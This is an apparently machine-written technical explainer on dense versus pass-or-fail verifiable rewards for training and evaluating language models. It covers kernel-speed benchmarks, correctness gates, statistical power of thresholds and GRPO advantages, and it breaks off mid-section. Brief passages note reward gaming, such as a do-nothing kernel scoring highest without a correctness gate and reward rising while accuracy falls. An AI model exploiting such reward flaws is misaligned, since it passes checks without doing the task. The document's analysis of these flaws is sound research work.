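# Dense and binary verifiable rewards: what graded scores change in training and selecting language models

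## What is a verifiable reward, and when is it dense?

A verifiable reward is a score that a program gives to a language model's output by a fixed rule, and that is used to train the model. No person or second model judges the output. The program, or deterministic evaluator, may run the output as code, compare it with a known answer, or check it as a formal proof. Some evaluators return only pass or fail, while others return a number on a scale, such as how many times faster a piece of code runs than the version it replaces. Researchers often call these graded scores dense, but they also use the word for at least two other properties, and a result about one property may not hold for another.

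### How a language model learns from scores

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Starting from a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the output ends. This procedure is sampling. The probability of a whole output y for a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

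P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Because each token involves a random draw, the same prompt can produce a correct program one time and a broken one the next.

A model first acquires these probabilities by predicting the next token in a huge body of existing text. Reinforcement learning is a later stage, in which the model learns from scores on its own output. The training software samples a group of complete outputs, called rollouts, for the same prompt, and an evaluator gives each rollout a numerical score, its reward. An optimization algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, to make rollouts with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, treats a reward as high or low relative to the other rewards in its group. The software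 then samples the next round of rollouts from the adjusted model.

The algorithm needs only the reward's numerical value. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that the reward does not have to be differentiable, so nobody has to supply a formula for how a small change in the text would change the score. A compiler or a stopwatch can therefore supply the reward.

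### Where the term RLVR comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method for chatbots, people compare outputs and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Those predictions become the reward. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the second model with a checking program. Lambert's textbook on both methods, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts two prompts. The first is a request for an explanation of opportunity cost, which has no definitive correct answer, so its score depends on judgements of clarity and helpfulness. The second is a request for the sum of the primes below 20, which a short program can score by extracting the final answer, comparing it with 77, and returning 1 or 0.

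Lambert and his co-workers coined the term in 2024, in their work on the Tülu 3 open models. They first planned to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards", but many problems can be checked without having a single true answer. For example, many different programs can compute the Fibonacci sequence correctly, and the same tests can verify all of them.

This kind of training predates its name. Lambert traces it to projects of 2022 and 2023, such as STaR, which used known answers to improve written-out reasoning, and to later work that took feedback from running code or theorem provers. OpenAI, with o1, and DeepSeek, with R1, were the first to deploy it successfully, and the rest of the industry soon followed. It has since spread well beyond mathematics and code. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports separate reinforcement learning runs for the largest model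 in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, each with a verifier that scores the outcome.

Definitions of RLVR differ in breadth. Lambert describes a function that returns a positive reward for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, though he also mentions partial credit for code. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, require a deterministic rule but allow binary or continuous feedback. Kyars, in *What is RLVR?*, gives the broadest definition, which includes checkable outcomes, executable feedback, formal validation and "other reliable forms of verification". Tehrani and colleagues' definition suits this report best because it specifies the type of evaluator but not how finely the evaluator grades.

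### Three meanings of "dense"

In one sense, a reward is dense if its score can take many values. Barnes (2026), in *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, calls the speed-up of a GPU program a dense reward because it varies continuously, from 0 to more than 10. The evaluator still gives each finished output a single number.

"Dense" can also describe where in the output the rewards fall. *VeriGate* (2026) separates outcome rewards, which assign one number to a full solution, from process rewards, which score the intermediate steps. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) uses "reward density" in this sense, for methods that replace the single score at the end with feedback on each token or step. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, built such a reward for mathematics problems. They cut each solution at five points, sampled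 continuations from each cut, and recorded what fraction reached the right answer. Each segment's reward was the change in that fraction from its start to its end.

With four continuations per cut, the continuations made up 91% of all tokens generated in training. At an equal token budget, a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended 14.3 percentage points less accurate than the same model trained with ordinary pass-or-fail rewards. This is evidence about how many tokens it takes to credit individual steps, not about graded scores, the other sense of "dense", because the check on the final answer stayed binary throughout. Timing a finished program to give it a graded score uses no extra tokens.

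People also call a reward sparse when the model hardly ever earns it, and dense when it is often above zero. Density in this sense depends on the model and the task as much as on the evaluator. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports training a video model on different puzzles with the same pass-or-fail reward. On mazes, which the model already solved 66.1% of the time, success rose to 72.9% over 1,000 training steps. On FlowFree, a harder puzzle, success only went from 2.4% to 2.5%. Clay and colleagues found a similar difference when they rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably after a plateau of 40 steps, while a smaller model that started near 0.5% never did.

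Papers often treat these meanings of "dense" as one, which is understandable because partial credit tends to give a score more values and raise more outputs above zero. For agents that work in a computer terminal, *T1* (2026) replaced a reward for solving the whole task with one for the number of checks the agent satisfied, so attempts that had all scored zero received different scores. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) similarly argues that when every rewritten search question in a group fails to retrieve the answer, a graded reward can still give a higher score to the one that recovered the key name. That reward comes partly from a judge model, so it is dense but not deterministic.

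The number of values a reward can take also doesn't determine how often it is above zero. A speed-up can take any value from zero upwards, but a model whose code never compiles always scores zero. Tehrani and colleagues started from GPT-5 partly to avoid this, after training on smaller open models had quickly stalled. A pass-or-fail reward has only two values, but it is above zero half the time on a problem that the model solves half the time.

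From here on, we use "dense" as Barnes does, to describe a graded reward for a finished output that can take many values, whereas a binary reward can take only two.

### From pass or fail to a graded score

The table lists tasks in order of how finely an evaluator can score their outputs, from only pass or fail to almost any value on a scale. A unit test, which appears in two rows, is a short check that runs a program on one input and compares the result with the expected one.

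| Task | What the evaluator computes | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checking | Whether a proof checker accepts every step of a formal proof | 0 or 1 |
| Exact maths answer | Whether the final answer, extracted from the output, equals the stored answer | 0 or 1 |
| All tests passed | Whether the program gives the expected result on every unit test | 0 or 1 |
| Test pass rate | Tests passed, divided by tests run | n + 1 values for n tests |
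| Distance from a target | The fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the output into the target text; a smaller distance earns a larger reward | Whole numbers, up to the length of the longer text |
| Speed-up | The baseline's running time, divided by the new program's running time, if the new program is correct | Any number from 0 upwards |
| Numerical bound | Whether a mathematical construction obeys the rules of the problem, and how good a bound it proves; for circles packed into a square without overlap, the sum of their radii | Any number the problem allows |

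Density is thus a matter of degree, and for some tasks the designer can choose it. Lambert gives the example of a coding problem that asks for a function returning the nth Fibonacci number and tests it on 0, 1 and 10, where the correct results are 0, 1 and 55. Suppose a model writes a function that returns its input. It passes the tests for 0 and 1 and fails the test for 10. It earns 0 if the reward requires every test to pass, but two thirds if the reward is the fraction of tests passed, even though it has none of the logic needed to compute Fibonacci numbers. Partial scores are informative only to the extent that they track real progress towards a solution.

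Clay and colleagues used edit distance, in the fifth row, for a graded version of their film quotation task. The evaluator compares the finished text with the target and returns one number, so this is another reward that can take many values without being given at every step.

### KernelBench and the correctness gate

Much of the research on dense rewards uses speed as its score, and much of that work relies on the benchmark *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU, the type of chip that does most of the computing for AI. KernelBench has 250 tasks: 100 single operations such as a matrix multiplication, 100 short sequences of operations, and 50 complete neural network architectures. In each task, the model is given a reference program in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, and has to write a faster program with the same outputs.

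The evaluator first compiles the new program. It then runs the new program and the reference on five sets of random inputs and compares their outputs. If the outputs match, it times both programs, with three warm-up runs and then 100 timed runs each. The speed-up is the reference's mean time divided by the new program's. If the reference takes 2 milliseconds and the new program takes 1, the speed-up is 2.

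A program that fails to compile, crashes or gives wrong outputs scores zero, however fast it runs. This rule is a correctness gate. *ConCuR* (2025), on training models to write kernels, puts it in one line:

score = (reference time ÷ new time) × 1[correct]

The last factor is 1 if the program is correct and 0 otherwise. Barnes uses the same rule as a training reward. Without this factor, a program that does nothing would score highest because it would run fastest.

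A correctness gate discards information if some wrong programs are nearly right, but for GPU kernels it seems to discard little. Ouyang and colleagues tested 100 generated kernels on 5 random inputs, then on 100 random inputs. Fifty were correct on every input both times. Nineteen produced wrong values on every input. The other 31 did not compile, crashed or returned an output of the wrong shape. No kernel in the sample was correct on only some inputs, whereas an ordinary program can pass some of its unit tests and fail others. Passing the gate still doesn't prove that a kernel always agrees with the reference program, because the gate tests only a handful of inputs.

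Once a kernel passes the correctness check, its speed can be scored in different ways. If the reward is the plain speed-up, a correct kernel that runs at a hundredth of the reference's speed gets 0.01, almost the same as a wrong one. Tehrani and colleagues instead give a correct kernel the reward σ(1 + speed-up − 1.8), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to between 0 and 1. The slowest correct kernel then gets about 0.31, one that only matches the reference's speed gets 0.55, one with a speed-up of 2 gets 0.77, and one with a speed-up of 5 gets 0.99. Both rewards are dense, but they favour different kernels, because the second gives credit for correctness alone and adds almost nothing for speed-ups beyond 5.

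### fast_1 and pass@k

Researchers usually report results on KernelBench in a coarser form than the speed-up itself. The measure fast_1 is the share of samples that are correct and faster than the baseline:

fast_1 = (number of samples that are correct and have a speed-up above 1) ÷ (number of samples)

This is Barnes's version of the measure. Ouyang and colleagues, who devised it, count tasks instead of samples, which gives the same result when a model has one attempt at each task. They also allow any cut-off p in place of 1. With a cut-off of 0, the measure is the share of correct programs.

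Every such measure uses a threshold to turn a graded score, the speed-up, into pass or fail. Suppose there are four kernels, one of them wrong and the others with speed-ups of 0.9, 1.01 and 13. Their fast_1 is 50%, and their mean gated score is 3.7. If the best kernel had a speed-up of only 1.02, fast_1 would still be 50%, but the mean would drop to 0.7. Ouyang and colleagues found a speed-up of 13 in a model-written kernel that multiplies by a diagonal matrix. The kernel only scales each row, so it doesn't need to load all the zeros.

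Thresholded and graded measures can lead to different conclusions. In the first KernelBench results, from early 2025, the best models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) finds that the best newer models beat PyTorch on about half of the benchmark's problems. Yet the average speed-up of GPT-5.5, the strongest of them, is 0.88 even when only correct solutions count, so its kernels are slower than PyTorch's overall.

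With several attempts per task, a common measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples passes. If every sample passes independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

so a model with a 10% chance per sample has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten. A pass can mean a correct answer, or a kernel that is both correct and faster than the baseline. On the 100 KernelBench tasks that combine a few operations, the model DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on 4% with a single attempt and on 37% with 100 samples each. Had every task offered the same 4% chance, 100 samples would have solved about 98% of them. The chance of success evidently varies a great deal from task to task, and for some tasks it may be close to zero. The measure pass@k needs a threshold to define a pass; its counterpart for graded scores, max@k, is the expected best score among the k samples.

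### What "deterministic" covers

A deterministic evaluator gives the same score whenever the outputs and running times are the same. Checking a proof or a numerical answer again therefore gives the same verdict, but running times vary from one run to the next even when the program and the machine do not change. On KernelBench, their standard deviation stays below 3% of the mean, and averaging over 100 runs reduces the error further. Barnes took the median of only five runs to save time. For a kernel with a true speed-up of 1.01, a small timing error barely changes the graded score but can push the measured speed-up below the threshold and turn a pass into a fail.

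Hardware affects the measured speed-up more than noise does. On those same 100 tasks, kernels written by DeepSeek-R1 had a fast_1 of 36% on an Nvidia L40S GPU and 47% on an Nvidia A10G. A speed-up therefore depends on the machine as well as the program, and a model trained on speed-ups from one machine learns to write for that machine.

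## Does a dense score reveal regressions that pass or fail hides?

A regression is a change that makes a model worse. Barnes argues that KernelBench's continuous speed-up scores expose small regressions during training "that binary rewards would mask", and that studies using sparser rewards may miss them.

A dense score can reveal a regression that pass or fail hides. Suppose every program a model writes runs at 2.0 times the baseline's speed, and after more training every program runs at 1.5 times. The mean speed-up has fallen by a quarter, but every program still beats the baseline, so fast_1 is 100% before and after. Extra samples would not make the pass rate reveal the slowdown, because the true pass rate has not changed.

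A dense score can also hide a regression that pass or fail reveals. Suppose all of a model's kernels are correct, with a speed-up of 1.2. After more training, a tenth of them are wrong and the rest reach 1.4. The mean gated score rises from 1.2 to 1.26, while fast_1 falls from 100% to 90%. Each sample's graded score still records whether the kernel was correct, but in the mean, extra speed makes up for lost correctness.

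In practice, scores vary from sample to sample, so a pass/fail threshold usually weakens the evidence of a decline without removing it. How much it weakens the evidence depends on how the scores are distributed.

### The cost of a threshold for normally distributed scores

Take two checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at different points in training. Suppose the earlier checkpoint's scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the later checkpoint's mean is lower by a small amount δ. With n samples from each, the difference between the two sample means has a standard error of σ√(2/n). The decline therefore amounts to this many standard errors:

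(δ/σ) × √(n/2)

Now count a sample as a pass if it scores above a threshold t. Let z = (t − μ)/σ, the threshold's distance from the mean in standard deviations. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution below z, and φ(z) for the height of its bell curve at z. The pass rate is 1 − Φ(z), and lowering the mean by δ reduces it by about φ(z) × δ/σ, because only samples near the threshold change sides. The difference between two measured pass rates has a standard error of √(2Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z))/n). In standard errors, the same decline is now

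(δ/σ) × √(n/2) × φ(z) / √(Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z)))

Evidence measured this way grows with the square root of n, so the square of the extra factor tells us what each sample is worth after thresholding:

relative efficiency = φ(z)² / (Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z)))

At a relative efficiency of 0.5, pass-or-fail scores need twice as many samples as graded ones. The formula gives 2/π, or about 0.64, for a cutoff at the median, and *Scattering Measures and Information Geometry* (2026) derives the same fraction for a normal measurement reduced to one bit. According to *Transparent Meta-Analysis of Prospective Memory and Aging*, a cutoff shrinks a standardized difference between groups, multiplying it by the square root of the formula's value.

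Medical statisticians have long known about this problem, because clinical trials often turn a measurement such as weight loss into "responder" or "non-responder". Snapinn and Jiang (2007), in *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect*, calculated how many patients a trial needs for a 90% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations. A comparison of means needs 526 patients per group, and the last column of the table gives the number per group for a comparison of response rates.

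| Threshold's distance above the mean | Relative efficiency | Samples needed, compared with graded scores | Patients per group, from Snapinn and Jiang |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 1.6 times | 827 |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.44 | 2.3 times | 1,204 |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.13 | 7.6 times | 4,053 |

A cut-off of 5% weight loss separates patients who lost 4.9% from those who lost 5.1%, although they hardly differ, and treats a loss of 5.1% the same as one of 20%.

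For GPU kernels, a threshold at the baseline's speed can fall close to the median, where a pass/fail score loses the least information. *KernelBenchX* (2026), a separate benchmark of model-written kernels, found a median speed-up of 1.0008 among all correct kernels. But the share of correct kernels slower than PyTorch varied with the hardware, from 18% on an Nvidia A100 to 76% on an L20. If the logarithms of the speed-ups were normally distributed, a pass/fail cut at 1 would need about 2.1 times as many samples as a graded score on the A100, and 1.9 times as many on the L20. The split between faster and slower kernels can be far more uneven on a single task. If every kernel is comfortably faster than the baseline, a moderate slowdown leaves fast_1 unchanged.

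### When extreme scores hide a decline

Speed-ups are rarely normally distributed, because a few can be enormous. Barnes sampled 64 kernels for each of five tasks and lists the best speed-up for each task: 859.8, 191.7, 23.8, 15.6 and 13.6. Halving the largest would lower the mean of 220.9 by 39%, while halving the other four together would lower it by only 11%. The later section on cheating covers whether such speed-ups are genuine, but they affect the mean in the same way whether or not they are.

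Averaging the logarithms of the speed-ups solves much of this problem, because halving a speed-up lowers its logarithm by the same amount whether it starts at 860 or at 14. Converting that average back gives the geometric mean, which would fall by 13% if the one kernel slowed and by 43% if the four did. *KernelGenBench* (2026) uses the geometric mean for a related reason. Speed-ups of 0.5 and 2 have an arithmetic mean of 1.25, which looks like progress, but a geometric mean of 1.

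Heavy tails can also reverse the earlier result and make pass-or-fail scores the better detector. Suppose the logarithms of the speed-ups are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and training slows every kernel by the same small percentage. The plain mean falls by that percentage, but its sampling noise grows quickly with s. Compared with averaging the logarithms, its relative efficiency is

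s² / (e^(s²) − 1)

A threshold at the median has an efficiency of 0.64 relative to the mean of the logarithms, regardless of s. The plain mean therefore beats the threshold only when s is below about 0.92, meaning that kernels typically lie within a factor of 2.5 of the median. At s = 2, the plain mean needs about 13 times as many samples as the mean of the logarithms, while the threshold needs only 1.6 times as many.

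Snapinn and Jiang describe another exception, in which a treatment changes the spread of outcomes but not the mean, so only the response rate differs between groups. Training could have this effect if it led a model to write fewer very slow and fewer very fast kernels.

A geometric mean, which averages logarithms, can still hide a large slowdown behind a larger speed-up. *GSO* (2025), a benchmark in which AI agents speed up real software projects, points out that speed-ups of 0.1 and 1,000 on two tests have a geometric mean of 10, although the first test now runs ten times slower. It instead combines the tests for a task with the harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average of 1/speed-up, which gives 0.2 in this example. It then applies a threshold, and its headline measure is the share of tasks on which the agent's code reaches at least 95% of a human expert's performance.

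A few slow tasks can instead distort the harmonic mean. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, examined SWE-fficiency, a 498-task benchmark whose leaderboard uses the harmonic mean. The ten worst tasks carried 58.5% to 82.8% of a submission's score weight, and capping the penalty for slow tasks changed the rank of six of the eight submissions compared.

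Graded scores still have to be averaged, and the choice of average can change which model comes first. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), Hy4-Preview has the highest geometric mean, at 2.13, while GPT-6 Astra leads on the harmonic mean and on the thresholds at 1.25 and 2. *AdaExplore* (2026) caps speed-ups at 10 before averaging and also reports the shares above 1.2 and 2. Barnes, who argued for graded scores as a way to spot declines, still calls fast_1 the "operative metric", reasoning that raw speed-ups mostly reflect how much room for improvement each task has.

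### Barnes's evidence

Barnes's experiment used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. Barnes first trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning on 80 KernelBench tasks, after which it wrote correct kernels 98.4% of the time, with a mean speed-up of 0.87. Barnes then applied test-time training, which updates a model's weights on the problems it has to solve, to five tasks that were not in the earlier training. At each step the model wrote 32 kernels per task, 160 in total. GRPO used their speed-ups to adjust a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original weights stayed fixed.

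The table converts Barnes's percentages for one run back into counts. Each entry is the number of kernels, out of 32, that were correct and faster than the baseline.

| Task | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 15 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 12 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 14 | 12 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 13 |
| 15 | 12 | 11 | 13 | 10 | 13 | 10 |
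| All, out of 160 | 60 | 64 | 68 | 58 | 58 | 66 |
| fast_1 | 37.5% | 40.0% | 42.5% | 36.3% | 36.3% | 41.3% |

Barnes attributes the fall after step 2 to over-sharpening, in which training concentrates probability on a few early successes and loses better, rarer solutions. But a fall of ten kernels out of 160 could easily be chance. If a task's true pass rate is p, the rate measured on 32 samples has a variance of p(1 − p)/32. Adding up p(1 − p) over the five tasks gives 0.701 at step 2 and 0.604 at step 3. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then

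√((0.701 + 0.604) / (25 × 32)) = 0.040

or 4.0 percentage points. The drop is 6.25 points, about 1.5 standard errors. For two steps picked in advance, noise alone would produce a drop this large about 6% of the time. Step 2 wasn't picked in advance, however. It is the highest of the six values, and whatever follows a maximum is likely to be lower even if nothing has changed. Across all six steps fast_1 has a standard deviation of 2.7 points, and sampling noise by itself would give 2.7 to 3.0.

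Some individual tasks probably did change. Task 4 went from 3 successes to 15 in two steps, a rise of 3.7 standard errors, and it accounts for seven of the ten kernels lost at step 3. This weakly supports a reversal on one task but doesn't establish a general decline.

Other results in the paper suggest even more noise. The unadapted model scores 37.5% in this run but 31.9% in another with the same tasks and random seed, so two measurements of the same weights differ by almost as much as the supposed regression. Across three seeds, the best checkpoint's fast_1 has a standard deviation of 11.3 points. The step labels are also uncertain, because in Barnes's pseudocode each step's score comes from kernels the model wrote before that step's update. If the actual code does the same, steps 0 and 1 both describe the unadapted model.

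The bigger problem for the claim is that fast_1 is a pass-or-fail measure. It records only whether each kernel beat the baseline, so the decline was visible without a dense score. A test of the claim would calculate the mean logarithm of the speed-up on the same kernels and check whether it fell by more standard errors than fast_1 did. Barnes also leaves training with thresholded speed-ups to future work, so there is no binary run for comparison.

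One of Barnes's checks uses the graded speed-ups. Barnes took 320 kernels written before test-time training and calculated each one's surprisal, its negative log-probability under the model, after every step. The rank correlation between surprisal and speed-up went from −0.20 at the start to −0.28 after eight steps. A negative correlation means that slower kernels tended to be more surprising to the model, so these figures suggest the opposite of Barnes's conclusion that training made the model more confident in its worst kernels. The figures also pool five tasks with vastly different speed-ups.

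### Measured gains in evaluating language models

Better evidence for graded scores comes from work outside kernel writing. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested whether quantization, which saves memory by storing weights as less precise numbers, had damaged a model. On the question set TruthfulQA, they scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with reference answers. They then tested for a decline twice, once using the graded scores and once counting only scores above 0.5 as passes.

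| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Average score | p-value, graded | p-value, cut at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.22% | – | – |
| 8-bit weights | 58.21% | 0.0014 | 0.047 |
| 4-bit weights | 55.26% | 0.00001 | 0.042 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a decline at least this large if the models were equally good. For the 8-bit version, the two p-values correspond to about 3.0 and 1.7 standard errors, so the thresholded test would need roughly three times as many questions to match the graded one. For the 4-bit version, it would need at least six times as many, since 0.00001 was the smallest p-value the graded test could return. These ratios are rough estimates from single comparisons, but both are well above the 1.6 that the normal formula gives for a cut at the median.

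Kübler and colleagues also counted the questions on which each model scored higher. For the 8-bit version, this gave a p-value of 0.0018, almost as low as the full graded test, so most of the information lost to the cut-off there was which model scored higher, and the size of the gap added little. For the 4-bit version, the count did much worse than the graded test, with a p-value of 0.023.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compared, on a larger scale, a graded metric with each benchmark's usual pass-or-fail metric, such as accuracy or pass@1. The graded metric was bits per byte, which measures how little probability a model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. The paper defined signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a set of models, and noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints.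 Both were divided by the average score.

For models with a billion parameters, switching to bits per byte raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on the school mathematics set GSM8K, from 2.0 to 41.8 on the programming set MBPP, and from 10.0 to 31.5 on the average of all 30 benchmarks. On MBPP, it also raised how often pairs of 150-million-parameter models trained on different data ranked in the same order as their billion-parameter counterparts, from 68.3% to 95.3%. Small models solve almost none of these problems, so their pass rates carry little information, but the probability they give to a correct solution can still improve.

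However, that comparison changes more than the number of possible scores. Bits per byte measures how probable a model finds a reference answer that someone else wrote, and that probability can rise without the model getting better at writing its own answers. The gains in Heineman and colleagues' work show that a smoother metric helps in choosing training data, but they do not isolate the effect of a threshold as Kübler and colleagues' test does.

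A graded score also doesn't help when there is hardly any difference to measure. Chen and colleagues reran the reference solutions of three speed benchmarks on four types of cloud machine. On GSO, the median solution cut running time by 54%, and repeated measurements of the same solution varied by 3.8 percentage points. On SWE-Perf, the measurements varied by only 1.4 points, but that was still 43 times the median solution's 0.03% cut in running time.

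### How to compare two checkpoints

Whether scores are dense or binary, both checkpoints should attempt the same tasks and be compared task by task. Kübler and colleagues did this with pass-or-fail scores, testing a model on 25,282 questions with and without compressing its key-value cache, part of its working memory, to 8 bits. Only the original model was right on 1,241 questions, and only the compressed version was right on 1,042, so accuracy fell by 0.79 points. That drop would be about 1.8 standard errors if the two accuracies came from separate question sets, but it is more than 4 in the paired comparison, which ignores questions on which the two versions agree. With this method, the team could detect a drop of 0.3 points in a larger model.

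Pairing works for graded scores too, but the sample size is harder to plan. With pass-or-fail scores, the variance of the paired differences depends only on how often the two models disagree. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes that for graded scores, this variance has to be measured separately for each metric and model family.

Sampling several answers per question adds to the gain from pairing. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides noise into variation in a model's answers to the same question and variation due to the choice of questions. More answers per question reduce only the first kind, but it was usually the larger in Wang's data. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically have to differ by 11 points before an unpaired test finds the difference significant. Pairing lowers that to 8 points, and pairing with repeated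 answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Repeating a task also makes binary results denser, because 32 attempts give a pass rate with 33 possible values. Researchers must first average the repeats within each task, since Kübler and colleagues show that counting them as independent questions can make a chance difference look highly significant. For Barnes's five tasks, detecting a true drop of 6.25 points with 80% probability would require about 105 kernels per task at each step, assuming a conventional two-sided 5% test.

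Speed-ups call for a few more precautions:

- **Use the same machine for both checkpoints.** On *KernelBenchX*, a kernel's highest speed-up across machines was typically 2.15 times its lowest, and in one case 21.4 times.
- **Report correctness separately from speed.** A wrong kernel scores zero, which has no logarithm, so the average logarithm can cover only correct kernels. That average can rise merely because the model has stopped getting its slower kernels right.
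- **Repeat the training with several seeds.** Thousands of samples from one checkpoint can measure that checkpoint precisely, but they cannot show whether another training run would decline at the same step.
- **Draw new samples for the chosen checkpoint.** The scores that made it look best are likely to flatter it.

Very small evaluations are risky even for ranking. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions one whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500.

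### Stopping training at the first drop

A score that showed a regression promptly would let developers stop training before the model got worse. Barnes proposes stopping as soon as fast_1 falls and keeping the previous checkpoint. In the run above, this rule selects step 2, the best of the six. But when Barnes trained on Task 14 alone, fast_1 fell from 37.5% to 34.4%, returned to 37.5%, and reached 56.3% at step 4. The rule would have stopped training at the first drop and kept the original model.

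Noise makes such false alarms common. Suppose each step truly adds 2.5 points and the difference between two steps has a standard error of 4 points, as in Barnes's run. A step will look like a decline about 27% of the time. If graded scores brought the full 1.6-fold gain in efficiency, that rate would fall only to about 22%. Four times as many samples would reduce it to 11%.

Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints takes less compute, since it reuses scores the developer already has. Heineman and colleagues used partly trained models to predict which would be better at the end of training. A moving average of recent scores predicted the order better than a single checkpoint at almost every stage. In an example from Wang, two training runs started from the same checkpoint and differed by 1.7 standard errors on 500 software tasks. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints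 raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

A stopping rule should also use a score separate from the training reward. Verma reports a run whose reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so a rule triggered by a drop in reward would not have stopped it.

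## How does reward density change a reinforcement learning update?

A graded score affects only how precisely developers can measure a model during evaluation, but in training it also affects what the model learns, because the optimizer turns differences between scores into changes in probability. When all the rollouts in a group fail or all pass, a binary reward produces no update, but a dense reward can. But a dense reward also changes what training maximizes, and under GRPO a meaningless 1% difference in score can affect the update as much as the difference between success and failure.

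### The policy gradient

Let θ stand for the model's weights, and π_θ(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to output y for prompt x. Reinforcement learning tries to maximize the expected reward, averaged over the training prompts and the outputs the model samples for them:

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)]

The policy gradient differentiates the model's probabilities, not the reward:

∇J(θ) = E[(R(x, y) − b) × ∇ log π_θ(y | x)]

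The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make y more likely. The factor in brackets sets the size and sign of the move. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, also reads the formula as a direction multiplied by a number for how good the output was.

The number b is a baseline. Any choice of b that does not depend on y leaves the average update unchanged, because probabilities sum to 1 and no update can raise them all. But a good baseline makes the updates less noisy. If b is the model's usual reward on the prompt, outputs that score above b become more likely and outputs that score below it become less likely. The difference R − b is called the output's advantage.

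### Advantages in GRPO and RLOO

GRPO and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) both take their baseline from the group. For N rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_N, mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantages are

GRPO: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) ÷ (σ + ε)

RLOO: Aᵢ = rᵢ − (mean of the other N − 1 rewards)

The constant ε, often 0.000001, only prevents division by zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that RLOO's advantage equals (rᵢ − μ) × N/(N − 1). For 16 rollouts that factor is 16/15, which a slightly lower learning rate would cancel. The important difference between RLOO and GRPO is that GRPO divides by σ. Dr. GRPO, a later variant, drops this division, so it is almost the same as RLOO.

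### What a binary reward does

With a binary reward, the advantages depend only on how many rollouts in the group succeed. For groups of 16:

| Successes | GRPO, each success | GRPO, each failure | RLOO, each success | RLOO, each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | +1.00 | −0.07 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.80 | −0.27 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.53 | −0.53 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | +0.07 | −1.00 |
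| 16 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

Bay and Yearick add these advantages up into a single formula. Suppose k of the N rollouts succeed, and write s₊ for the average of ∇ log π_θ over the successes and s₋ for its average over the failures. The whole GRPO update for the prompt is then

update = σ × (s₊ − s₋), with σ = √(k(N − k)) ÷ N

With binary rewards, the update always points from a group's failures towards its successes. GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation σ of the group's rewards, which makes the update's strength proportional to σ. RLOO skips this division, so its update's strength is proportional to σ². A group with one success in 16 therefore gets about half the weight of an evenly split group under GRPO, but only about a quarter under RLOO.

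Over many large groups, this difference means that RLOO maximizes the average success rate p, while GRPO maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p, which rises steeply near 0 and 1. Under GRPO, raising a prompt's success rate from 1% to 2% adds 0.083 to its term in that average, about four times as much as raising another prompt's from 50% to 51%. GRPO therefore gives more weight to very hard and very easy prompts. Both algorithms still favour more successes on any single prompt, because 2 arcsin √p always rises with p.

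### Silent groups

If every rollout in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick call such a group silent. With a binary reward and a success rate of p, this happens with probability

pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ

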